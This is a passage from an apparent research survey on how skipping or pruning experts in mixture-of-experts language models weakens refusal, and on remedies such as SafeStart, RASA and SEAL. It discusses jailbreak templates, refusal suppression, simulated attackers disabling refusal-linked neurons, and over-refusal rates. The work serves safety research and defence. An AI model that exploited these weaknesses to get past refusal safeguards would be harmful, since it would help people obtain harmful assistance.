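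Truncation pushed 99.6% of Qwen1.5-MoE's refusals towards the harmless side, and those that turned harmful moved no further than the others. The two groups differed in how confident the original model had been about the first token of the refusal. Among the least confident third of refusals, 70% turned harmful, compared with 13% of the most confident third. This probably also explains why jailbreak templates expose the damage and plain requests mostly do not, since the model is more confident when it refuses plain requests.

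The first token also helps explain why some models became safer. The team measured how truncation changed the probability of starting with a refusal phrase in six models, on plain requests and under refusal suppression. In 16 of the 17 cases where harmful compliance changed by at least two points, this probability moved in the opposite direction. In Moonlight-16B, for example, refusal openings became more likely and harmful compliance fell. It is still unexplained why losing experts makes these openings more likely in some models and less likely in others.

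*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) studied two models without separate experts. Removing half of the individual weights usually changed which token position gave the most effective refusal direction, and the models tended to become less safe. Storing the weights at lower precision left the position unchanged, which is consistent with the finding that the 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE did not become less safe. But one pruned Llama-3 model answered more harmful requests even though its position stayed the same, so checking whether the position has moved is not a reliable way to detect a loss of safety.

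### Lost weight and lost experts

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used three controls to separate the effect of losing experts from the effect of losing gate mass. Suppose again that a token's four experts have gate weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and that truncation removes the fourth.

The first control keeps all four experts but reduces their weights to about 0.28, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.05, so the gate mass falls from 0.65 to 0.60, as it would under truncation. The second removes the fourth expert but raises the other weights to 0.325, 0.217 and 0.108, which keeps the gate mass at 0.65. The third replaces the fourth expert with the fifth-ranked one at the same weight of 0.05, so neither the number of experts nor the gate mass changes. The table shows the effect of each control on harmful compliance under refusal suppression, in percentage points.

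| Change | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Lower weights, all experts kept | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Fewer experts, gate mass kept | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Last expert replaced by the next in rank | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

The main cause differs between models. It is the missing expert in Qwen1.5-MoE and the lost weight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In OLMoE, about half of the rise appears only when both occur together. Rescaling the remaining weights would therefore help DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE but leave a rise of 12.3 points in Qwen1.5-MoE.

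The last row suggests a risk for methods that share experts across a batch, because they replace experts in this way. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, replacing one expert did more harm than removing two with the gate mass kept. But Opportunistic Expert Activation replaces experts only during decode, so the prompt and the first token keep their usual experts, which should limit the effect on refusal.

### How SafeStart works

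SafeStart decides how many experts to run from a token's position in the conversation. Let P be the number of prompt tokens, numbered from 0 to P − 1, and let N be the number of generated tokens to protect. The number of experts at position t is

$$k(t)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } t<P-1+N\\ k' & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where k is the model's usual number and k′ is the reduced one. The formula contains P − 1 because the last prompt token, at position P − 1, produces the first token of the answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues set N to 8.

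If the request from the bar owner who wants to post fake reviews of a rival comes to 150 tokens, including its template, Qwen1.5-MoE with SafeStart runs all four experts at positions 0 to 156. Position 149, the last in the prompt, produces the first token of the answer, and positions 150 to 156 produce the second to eighth. By then the model has begun to refuse, and it finishes the refusal with three experts from position 157 onwards. Without SafeStart, the truncated model's answer to this request had the same first token as the original model's and diverged at the second.

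After the router selects its usual experts, the patch replaces the surplus selections with a placeholder whose weight is zero, and the graphics processor reads no parameters for the placeholder. The patch does not change the router or the model's parameters. The same code works with top-p routing and threshold rules.

*SlimWise* (Park, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly to preserve accuracy in pruned models. The full model processes the prompt, a step called prefill, and a pruned model generates the answer using the full model's stored record of the prompt. Using the full model for prefill adds almost no time, because pruning barely speeds up that step. Pruning also changes how the model writes. Removing half of Qwen3.6-35B's experts cut the median length of its answers to a set of programming problems from about 2,300 tokens to 300. When the full model processed the prompt,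 the median returned to about 2,300.

### How well SafeStart preserves refusal

The table gives the change in harmful compliance under refusal suppression, in percentage points, before and after adding SafeStart to each skipping method. The LExI and ACE rows come from the separate set of 448 requests.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation to two thirds | +18.4 → −0.6 | +6.6 → +0.6 | +9.5 → +1.3 |
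| Truncation to half | +22.2 → +0.6 | +13.3 → −0.6 | +36.0 → +0.4 |
| Top-p | +30.1 → −2.1 | +11.2 → +1.3 | +8.9 → 0.0 |
| LExI | +16.1 → +0.7 | +15.7 → +2.0 | +30.8 → +2.9 |
| ACE, about half skipped | +21.0 → −0.4 | not reliable | +12.9 → +1.8 |
| Truncation to two thirds, 889 held-out requests | +21.4 → +0.6 | +5.8 → +2.6 | +10.3 → +0.8 |
| Truncation to half, 889 held-out requests | +26.1 → +0.4 | +13.2 → +1.8 | +36.9 → +3.9 |

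The held-out results are the strongest evidence, because the team had not used those requests to choose any setting. They also support protecting eight generated tokens rather than one, which had seemed enough on the original requests. On the held-out requests, protecting one token removed 81% of the rise across the three models, and protecting eight removed 90% (p = 0.043).

With ACE, part of the improvement comes from skipping fewer experts. Prompts make up much of the text in these tests, so protecting them cut the share of experts skipped in Qwen1.5-MoE from 48.7% to 20.7% at the heavier setting. A fairer comparison is with unprotected ACE at its lighter setting, which skipped 23.5% and still raised harmful compliance by 9.2 points. Skipping a similar share of experts was therefore much safer late in the answer. The same comparison shows no clear difference in OLMoE.

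SafeStart does not make the models refuse everything. On XSTest, Qwen1.5-MoE refused 24.0% of the safe questions both originally and with SafeStart. The patch is designed to reproduce the original model's behaviour, so it can also undo an accidental improvement. Under the role-play template, truncation alone lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful compliance by 4.4 points. With SafeStart, the rate was 2.8 points above the original, but this difference was not significant.

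SafeStart also improves accuracy. With half of the experts, the three models scored 3.6 to 3.9 points higher on GSM8K with SafeStart than with truncation alone. SafeStart restores MMLU scores almost exactly too, but this result is uninformative because the team scored MMLU from the first generated token, which SafeStart computes with all the experts. An operator who tests a model running SafeStart therefore needs tasks with longer answers.

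### What it costs in speed

When all requests in a batch start together, SafeStart keeps at least 85% of truncation's decode speedup at batch sizes of 8 and 32. With SafeStart at a batch size of 8, DeepSeek-V2-Lite decodes 23% faster than the original model, compared with 27% faster with truncation alone. SafeStart loses little speed because the protected opening is a small part of a typical answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 95.6% of the generated tokens still ran with three experts.

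Requests to a real server arrive at different times. In a simulation of this with one to four requests per second, SafeStart kept 60 to 65% of the reduction in time per token on Qwen1.5-MoE. Part of the shortfall came from the truncated model writing shorter answers, which left fewer requests running at once. When every answer had 256 tokens, SafeStart kept 72 to 83%. Timings for the other two models varied too much between runs to give a reliable figure.

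An operator could use SafeStart to cut more experts. With SafeStart and half the experts, the three models decode 38 to 44% faster than the originals at a batch size of 8, a larger speedup than ordinary truncation to two thirds gives. But the heavier cut lowers accuracy even with SafeStart. Qwen1.5-MoE scores 54.2% on GSM8K in this configuration, compared with 56.3% under ordinary truncation to two thirds and 58.7% for the original model. At large batch sizes, where skipping saves little time, the patch can run all the experts.

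SafeStart also gives up the time that truncation saves during prefill. The saving was only 3 to 6% of the time to first token in these tests, but it matters more for long prompts. Wang and colleagues kept all the experts for only about 4% of the tokens in 11,000-token prompts, mainly the instructions and the question, and the first token arrived about 14% sooner with almost no loss of accuracy. To do the same for refusal, the software would have to identify which part of a prompt contains the harmful request.

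### Where the protection is weaker

On the held-out requests, SafeStart met the team's target for Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE but not for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The target required the upper end of the 90% confidence interval to be less than 3 points above the original model. The upper end was 1.8 points above for Qwen1.5-MoE, 2.1 for OLMoE and 4.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. SafeStart removed only 56% of the rise in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so some weakening of refusal probably remains.

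DeepSeek-MoE-16B does not fit the first-token explanation. Under refusal suppression, harmful compliance rose by 13.8 points when the model was truncated to half of its experts, but fell by 6.6 points when the truncated model supplied only the first token and the original wrote the rest. A simulated version of SafeStart, in which the original model wrote the first eight tokens and the truncated model reprocessed all the text and continued, still removed the rise and left the rate 0.9 points below the original model's. The text of the opening was therefore enough to restore refusal. On plain requests, however, harmful compliance rose by 5.9 points with the simulation, compared with 5.1 under truncation alone.

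Protection also weakens when the decision to refuse comes later in the response. In one such test, the model complied with harmful requests more often with SafeStart than with truncation alone.

Models that reason before answering could have this problem routinely. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, writes its reasoning first, so its opening tokens do not determine whether it will refuse. The team did not test SafeStart on any model that works this way. Wang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-30B reasoned first, cutting experts at the end of the prompt had no detectable effect on its short answers. When they fed the same reasoning back as part of the prompt, cutting experts for its last two tokens lowered the score by 10.6 points. If refusal behaves similarly, the software would need to protect the tokens just before the final answer, but SafeStart computes those tokens with fewer experts.

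The team did not test attackers who know about SafeStart and adapt to it. The patch handles only single-turn conversations. In a longer conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, and vLLM normally reuses its stored record of them to save time. SafeStart computes most of that record with fewer experts, so the next prompt is not fully protected unless the software tracks how many experts produced each part. The patch does not yet support low-precision expert computation or spreading experts over several processors, which the largest open-weight models usually require.

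## What does permanent pruning do to safety and fairness?

There is almost no direct evidence on how ordinary expert pruning affects refusal. No one appears to have published an audit like the one for truncation, which would test a model on the same harmful requests before and after pruning. Researchers have tested pruned models for bias and truthfulness, and have measured how closely their predictions match those of the original model. The results suggest that pruning could weaken refusal without noticeably changing the scores engineers usually check, but they don't show how often this happens.

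### The calibration text decides which abilities survive

GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 321 billion parameters and 288 experts in each of its 42 mixture-of-experts layers. The developer OpenMOSE pruned it to 228 experts per layer. The model card, *GLM-5.3-Flash-REAP-250B-A18B*, describes several earlier attempts that failed.

OpenMOSE computed REAP scores twice, once on multilingual chat and once on programming problems with worked solutions, using 8.4 million tokens each time. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.714, where 1 would mean the same order. If each ranking is used to choose 224 experts to keep per layer, 88% of the chosen experts are the same and about 27 differ.

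Those 27 experts made a large difference. When OpenMOSE kept the 224 experts with the highest chat scores, the model lost most of its ability to program. The experts that specialise in code ranked around 240th on chat, just below the cut, but around 186th when the calibration text included code. When the model was pruned to 208 experts on code alone, it could still program but could no longer speak Japanese.

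Using eight times as much chat text did not help, since it changed only 8% of the selection. The model also had no idle experts. On 2.1 million tokens of chat and code, the router used all 12,096, and only 1.4% received less than a tenth of the average traffic.

To solve this, OpenMOSE ranked the experts separately on each kind of text and gave each expert its better rank. An expert that ranks 240th on chat and 100th on code counts as 100th, so it stays. The resulting model handled chat, code and Japanese acceptably in OpenMOSE's own trials. On held-out text, its predictions were slightly closer to the original model's than those of a version calibrated on mixed chat and code. According to the card, the mixed version had fewer experts removed, but it kept 224 experts while the final model kept 228. The mixed version's extra deletions may therefore explain part of the small difference.

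An engineer could apply the same procedure to refusal. Suppose H, the hypothetical expert for harmful requests, ranks 250th on chat and 260th on code, so OpenMOSE's rule would delete it. If the engineer added a third calibration set of harmful requests and the original model's refusals, and H ranked 20th on that set, the rule would keep H and drop an expert near the cutoff instead. No one seems to have tried this. Adding the third set would also limit how much the engineer could prune, because the 224 best experts for chat and the 224 best for code already add up to about 251 different experts out of 288.

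Jha and colleagues varied the calibration text more systematically when they tested REAM, their merging method. They removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts using ten mixtures of web text, mathematics and code. When the mixture contained no code, models pruned by frequency or by REAP scored close to zero on two programming tests but remained strong in mathematics.

A larger share of web text in the mixture correlated with better multiple-choice scores (0.96 for REAP) and worse written answers (−0.83). Choosing the mixture with the best multiple-choice score would therefore tend to produce a model that writes worse answers. This could affect refusals, which are written answers.

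REAM's average score on written answers ranged from 47.7% to 69.8% depending on the mixture of calibration data. The range was only 63.9% to 67.4% for HC-SMoE, which merges experts with similar outputs and ignores importance scores. *ConMoE* (2026) also found that three models that had lost half of their experts were less accurate when a single sample of Wikipedia text was used for every task than when each task had its own calibration data.

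None of these experiments measured refusal, but they show that pruning can remove an ability because the calibration text left it out, even though the model regularly uses the relevant experts. Refusal may be less vulnerable to pruning than Japanese if it relies on experts that also handle ordinary conversation, as the routing studies suggest it often does.

### Bias and safety benchmarks

The most direct study is Szentmiklossy (2026), *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, a poster from a July 2026 symposium at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Szentmiklossy compressed Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B in several ways and varied the proportion of safety data, presumably in the calibration text. The fairness and safety results of models with pruned or merged experts depended heavily on that proportion. Merging with HC-SMoE was the least stable method overall.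 Quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower precision, was generally steadier, but both it and removing individual weights still changed the results.

In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, HC-SMoE was also the method whose accuracy depended least on the calibration mixture. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour on fairness and safety tests.

Szentmiklossy also found that better benchmark results could be misleading. Some of the more heavily pruned models looked less erratic on certain fairness tests, but their answers to the same prompts differed more from the original model's. This may be because damage to a model can improve its fairness score. On a test such as CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference for stereotypes, a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would get a perfect score. The abstract gives the direction of all these effects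 but no figures for their size.

*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces an importance score called MAESTRO and reports figures for it on seventeen benchmarks, three of which are grouped as safety, bias and ethics. The three are TruthfulQA; Winogender, which tests whether gender stereotypes about occupations affect how a model interprets a pronoun; and Moral Stories, which tests whether a model recognises the action that fits a moral norm. None of the three includes requests for help with anything harmful.

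MAESTRO treats a token's path through the model as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is one expert in one layer. While the model writes 100 tokens in response to each calibration sample, the method counts C_ij, the number of tokens that use expert i in one layer and expert j in the next. It links the last layer back to the first, because each new token starts again at the bottom of the model. Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities P_ij, and the importance scores π are the long-run share of time that the chain spends in each state:

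$$P_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_m C_{im}},\qquad \pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

In each layer, MAESTRO deletes the experts with the lowest π. Goel and colleagues argue that this captures dependencies between layers that other scores miss. But the formula reduces to something much simpler. Let N_i be the number of tokens that use expert i. Every token uses k experts in each layer, so each of the N_i tokens adds k to row i, and the row total is kN_i. By the same reasoning, the total of column j is kN_j. Putting N in place of π then gives

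$$\sum_i N_i\,\frac{C_{ij}}{kN_i}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i C_{ij}=N_j$$

The selection counts therefore solve the equation, and the solution is unique apart from its scale. MAESTRO ranks experts by selection frequency, except for small differences at the beginning and end of each text. Unlike the usual frequency method, it counts selections while the model writes its own text. This seems to help a little. GPT-OSS-20B retained 98.9% of its original performance with this method, compared with 97.8% when selections were counted in a single pass.

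MAESTRO would therefore have the same weakness as frequency-based pruning if refusal depended on rarely used experts. It used 250 calibration samples from SlimOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

After pruning, the team fine-tuned every model briefly on 2,000 SlimOrca conversations, changing only the attention mechanism. The table shows the average score on the three safety, bias and ethics tests, where higher is better.

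| Method | GPT-OSS-20B, 25% deleted | GPT-OSS-20B, 50% deleted | Qwen3-30B, 25% deleted | Qwen3-30B, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.17 | 58.17 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| Random | 58.66 | 57.82 | 54.00 | 54.18 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 57.26 | 56.24 | 56.20 | 53.70 |
| REAP | 57.52 | 56.62 | 54.26 | 54.45 |
| MAESTRO | 57.97 | 56.14 | 53.95 | 53.81 |

Deleting experts at random gave a better safety average than MAESTRO in all four settings, although two of the differences are tiny. With a quarter of its experts deleted at random, GPT-OSS-20B even scored higher than the original model. The safety average probably hardly responds to damage, so I don't take these results as evidence that random pruning is good for safety. Deleting half of the experts at random lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on science and medical questions by 12 points, from 56.8 to 44.8, but its safety average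 by only 0.35.

A run without fine-tuning is stronger evidence for the same point. After MAESTRO deleted a quarter of its experts, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.9 on language understanding without fine-tuning and 73.9 with it. Its safety average barely differed, at 57.3 without fine-tuning and 58.0 with it. A test suite whose average changes so little when a model is this badly damaged could easily miss a change in refusal. Winogender and Moral Stories usually offer two options per question, so a model that guessed would get about half of the answers right.

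The losses in Qwen3-30B are larger, between 2.2 and 2.9 points in seven of its eight pruned or merged versions. The exception is HC-SMoE at 25%, where the loss is smaller.

The fine-tuning could account for part of that, because the original model did not go through it. Goel and colleagues call these benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real safety behaviour and strongly recommend targeted safety tests before deploying a pruned model.

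### Agreement with the original model

Another approach is to check whether a pruned model still makes the same predictions as the original on safety-related text. Song and Zheng did this for RAZOR, their score based on how well the remaining experts can replace a deleted one. They compared predictions on eight kinds of text. The calibration data covered four of them (mathematics, code, instruction following and tool use) but not the other four (chat, creative writing, safety and database queries).

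With half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's experts deleted, RAZOR stayed closer to the original model than REAP did on all eight kinds of text, including safety. In each of the other seven combinations of model and pruning rate, REAP matched or beat RAZOR on one to three of the eight.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for each next token, averaged over many tokens. Both models read the same text up to that point, so the pruned model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The measure is therefore poor at detecting lost refusals. Suppose the original model starts its answer with a refusal 60% of the time and the pruned model does so 30% of the time. If there are only two possible openings, the divergence at the first token is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. If the models agree on the other 99 tokens of a 100-token answer, the average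 is about 0.002, close to the zero that identical models would score, even though the pruned model refuses half as often.

Song and Zheng warn that agreement between a pruned model and the original on safety-related inputs does not show that the pruned model is safe or that pruning has preserved its alignment. They recommend independent safety tests before deployment. A pruned model also scores higher on agreement when it reproduces the original's harmful answers.

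OpenMOSE reports similar measurements for the pruned GLM-5.3-Flash on held-out chat and code. The average divergence was 0.453, and the pruned model's most probable next token matched the original's 86.0% of the time. The match rate was 92.4% where the original gave its top token a probability above 50%, so it must have been below 86.0% where the original was less certain. This matters for refusal because truncation mostly overturned the refusals that the original model was least confident about. If pruning acts in the same way, it would also overturn borderline refusals first.

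Measuring error layer by layer can also understate the damage. The chat-calibrated version lost its programming ability, but its layers' error on code was only about 26% higher than that of a version whose calibration data included code.

Pruning changes which experts process most tokens, so some disagreement with the original model is unavoidable. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, gave 100 everyday questions to pruned and merged versions of Qwen3-30B and compared the selected experts with the original's. A token kept all eight of its original experts in 32% of cases when three quarters of the experts were left, and in 8% when half were left. All eight changed in at most 0.2% of cases, so the typical token keeps some of its usual experts and loses others. Disabling a dozen experts linked to refusal, as in *SAFEx*, is a far smaller intervention.

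Pruning can also change how a model writes without affecting its scores much. After RAZOR deleted half of Qwen3.6-35B's experts, 25.8% of the model's answers to a set of programming problems hit the length limit, compared with 16.0% for the original.

### What the publishers of pruned models report

Pruning a model no longer requires much expertise. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* documents REAP as a ready-made procedure. People share the resulting models online, where the model card may be the only information a user sees.

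OpenMOSE's model card for the pruned GLM-5.3-Flash is unusually thorough. It describes the failed versions, lists the experts kept in every layer and warns that any ability missing from the calibration data may have suffered. But it includes no test of refusal or any other safety behaviour. Like the publisher of the pruned Kimi K3, OpenMOSE had not yet run standard benchmarks when it published the model.

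Cerebras, the chip company whose researchers helped develop REAP, emphasises coding tests in its announcement of the method. The half-size Qwen3-Coder-480B kept 96.7% of the original's performance on SWE-Bench, a set of problems from real software. These tests are sensible for a coding model, but they don't measure how it responds when someone asks it to write malicious software.

Card authors could fill this gap cheaply by putting the truncation audit's requests to the original and the pruned model.

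### Evidence from models without separate experts

Researchers have measured safety after pruning more carefully in ordinary models, which have no experts to delete. Pruning these models usually means setting individual weights to zero. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) applied seven compression methods to models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested them on more than 40 datasets. Their safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses requests for misuse and avoids refusing harmless requests.

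The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's. Wanda and SparseGPT remove half the weights, while GPTQ keeps every weight but stores each one in four bits.

| Model | Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 85.5 | 47.5 | 100.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
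| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT | 93.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |

After pruning, Llama lost more than half of its reasoning ability, but its safety score did not fall. Qwen kept over three quarters of its reasoning ability but lost more than a fifth of its safety score. Quantization with GPTQ preserved nearly all of both models' knowledge but lowered their safety scores by 13 to 16%. In the truncation audit, however, the 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, so lower precision has no consistent effect on safety either.

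Removing weights in a stricter pattern, two out of every four, damaged Qwen's reasoning much more but its safety score less. With Wanda, Qwen kept 50.5% of its reasoning score and 89.3% of its safety score. The safety score may have dropped less because a model that can no longer reason well is also worse at giving a usable harmful answer, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant, while truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with performance (0.73 to 0.90). Von Rad and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a compressed model's safety from its accuracy. The individual results in the table support this better than the correlation does, because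 a true correlation of 0.4 would be hard to rule out with only 17 combinations drawn from two original models.

If a pruned model refuses fewer requests of every kind, it does worse on harmful requests and better on harmless ones, and these changes partly cancel out in the combined safety score. Llama could therefore refuse less often after pruning despite its score of 100.7.

It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to expert pruning, because setting half of the weights to zero thins out every part of a network, while expert pruning removes whole parts and leaves the rest intact. The team tested how well a compressed Qwen3-30B predicts text, but its table of safety scores covers only the two ordinary models. Calibration mattered here too, since replacing web text with reasoning problems raised the pruned Llama's score on school mathematics from 36.9% to 55%, but the team did not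 try calibrating on harmful requests.

Results on bias in ordinary models are also mixed. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* compared pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) in Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models, using about 600 descriptions of people across 13 demographic categories. The effect on bias depended strongly on the model.

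A model's average score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantisation changed between 5% and 13.6% of answers from correct to incorrect or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study of 50 quantised models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Responses that the original model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

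## Can training make refusal survive the loss of experts?

Before anyone skips or prunes a model's experts, its developer can train it so that its refusals depend less on any one expert. Researchers have tried strengthening a few experts linked to refusal, spreading refusal over hundreds of experts, repairing the experts that jailbreaks activate, and training the shared expert. All four approaches make the complete model safer, but nobody appears to have tested any of them with a lower k or after deleting whole experts based on an importance score.

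Training could make the model more confident in its refusals, so that a small disturbance no longer overturns them. It could also spread refusal behaviour across more experts, so that the rest can compensate if one is missing.

### A few experts or several hundred

Masking 12 experts removed nearly a quarter of Qwen3-30B's refusals, so an obvious remedy is to strengthen such experts. *SAFEx* proposes doing this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an expert's original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and re-tests a version that adapts the 15 most active of the experts that *SAFEx* links to recognising harmful content or controlling the response.

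Their own method, MESA, trains 10% of all experts in Qwen3-30B and 15% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It first runs 1,000 examples through the model, half about safety and half general, and ranks the experts by how often they run. Each expert then gets a cost that depends on its percentile f, where 0 is the most used expert and 100 the least used:

$$C(f)=\frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

With α = 10, the setting for Qwen3-30B, the cost is lowest at about f = 27. It is twice as high for the most used expert and 20 times as high for an expert at f = 90. Sun and colleagues avoid the most used experts because those already handle harmful requests and have little left to learn, and the least used because changing them did the most damage to general ability. Their mathematical argument for this assumes that an expert's sensitivity to changes rises faster than its use falls, which is close to assuming the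 conclusion.

MESA next looks for shares of the routing, π, that have a low total cost without departing far from the observed shares P:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i C_i+\varepsilon\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,P)$$

This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. MESA trains the experts with the largest shares. On safety examples, those experts learn to give safe answers, and the router learns to send such requests towards low-cost experts. On general examples, a penalty keeps the router close to its original choices.

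The table gives the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak (a large set of jailbreak prompts) and accuracy in mathematics and programming. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every parameter on the same 30,000 examples.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | GSM8K | MBPP+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None | 43.4 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 16.2 | 34.4 |
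| | Reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
| | *SAFEx* repair | 64.0 | 63.5 | 44.2 |
| | MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 75.3 | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| | *SAFEx* repair | 96.4 | 96.1 | 61.0 |
| | MESA | 97.7 | 96.4 | 69.4 |

MESA is clearly the best choice for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The case for MESA is weaker on Qwen3-30B, because reinforcement learning made that model almost as safe without MESA's loss in programming ability. The *SAFEx* repair also did much better on Qwen3-30B than on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so improving refusal doesn't always require spreading it widely.

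The constraint on routing accounts for much of the preserved ability. When Sun and colleagues trained the chosen experts and the router in Qwen3-30B without this constraint, the GSM8K score fell to 49.2%. They did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain in safety could come from the model becoming too cautious.

### Repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Fine-tuning can make a mixture-of-experts model look safer while leaving the experts behind its harmful answers unchanged, because the router can learn to avoid them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut. They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks, which raised its share of harmless answers to at least 99%. When they forced each prompt back through the experts the original model would have used, the share fell to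 between 54% and 61%, depending on the type of jailbreak.

Their method, RASA, separates the two kinds of change. It starts from pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers. For every expert e in layer l, it computes

$$\Delta_{l,e}=P(\text{expert runs}\mid\text{jailbreak})-P(\text{expert runs}\mid\text{plain request})$$

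An expert that runs on 30% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the plain requests has a Δ of 0.2. RASA freezes the router and trains the experts with the highest Δ, about 10 to 15% of the total at a time, to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain request inside it, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}}\,\Vert\,\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

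Here L is the number of layers and each p̄ is the average routing distribution for one kind of prompt. The two phases alternate for three rounds.

Training on three types of jailbreak raised OLMoE's rate of harmless answers to such prompts from 10–47% to 98–100%. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 4–9% to 100%, and Mixtral's reached at least 97%. When Liang and colleagues forced OLMoE back onto its original routes, it still gave harmless answers at least 94% of the time. Neither OLMoE nor Qwen3-30B lost more than two points on any of five ability tests.

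This is also the only one of these methods with published results on over-refusal. It raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that Qwen3-30B refused from 5% to 24%, and the share that OLMoE refused from 17% to 24%. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B refused far more of them, between 50% and 97%.

The near-perfect scores are for the types of jailbreak that RASA used in training, although with different requests. After training on persuasive jailbreaks alone, Qwen3-30B still gave harmful answers to at least 94% of prompts in the other two styles. OLMoE generalised better to new requests. After training on all three styles, it gave harmless answers to between 87% and 99% of jailbreaks built from StrongREJECT.

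Training randomly chosen experts worked about as well as RASA against the jailbreak used in training, but it raised over-refusal by 22 to 72 points more. Developers can therefore teach refusal to almost any large group of experts, and choosing the group carefully mainly limits the side effects.

In the other experiment, the team restored the original parameters of the experts RASA had chosen in OLMoE. The share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when the same number of random experts were reset. RASA makes refusal independent of the route a prompt takes, but refusal still relies on a particular set of experts.

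Ordinary pruning would probably remove many of the experts that RASA trained. For each type of jailbreak, RASA selected between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts over the course of training, and 86 to 96% of these were in the first four layers. It therefore trained at least 202 of the 256 experts in those layers. Deleting half the experts in each layer would remove 128 of the 256, including at least 74 trained ones, whatever importance score the engineer used. It is unknown whether the remaining trained experts would be enough to preserve refusal.

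### Training the shared expert

Skipping and pruning usually spare the shared expert, so it is a natural place to put refusal. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA to train only this expert, changing at most 0.25% of a model's parameters.

SEAL learns from 41,251 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to the same request. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

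$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_{\text{safe}}|x)}{p_0(y_{\text{safe}}|x)}-\log\frac{p(y_{\text{harm}}|x)}{p_0(y_{\text{harm}}|x)}\right]\right)$$

In this formula, p is the trained model's probability of answer y to request x, p₀ is the original model's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, as in SEAL, making the safe answer 150 times as likely and the harmful one 1/150 as likely lowers the loss to 0.31.

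The table shows harmful compliance, in percent, before and after SEAL. For the last two columns, Meng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who disables neurons in the routed experts that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Neurons are the many small units inside an expert.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Plain, neurons disabled | Jailbreaks, neurons disabled |
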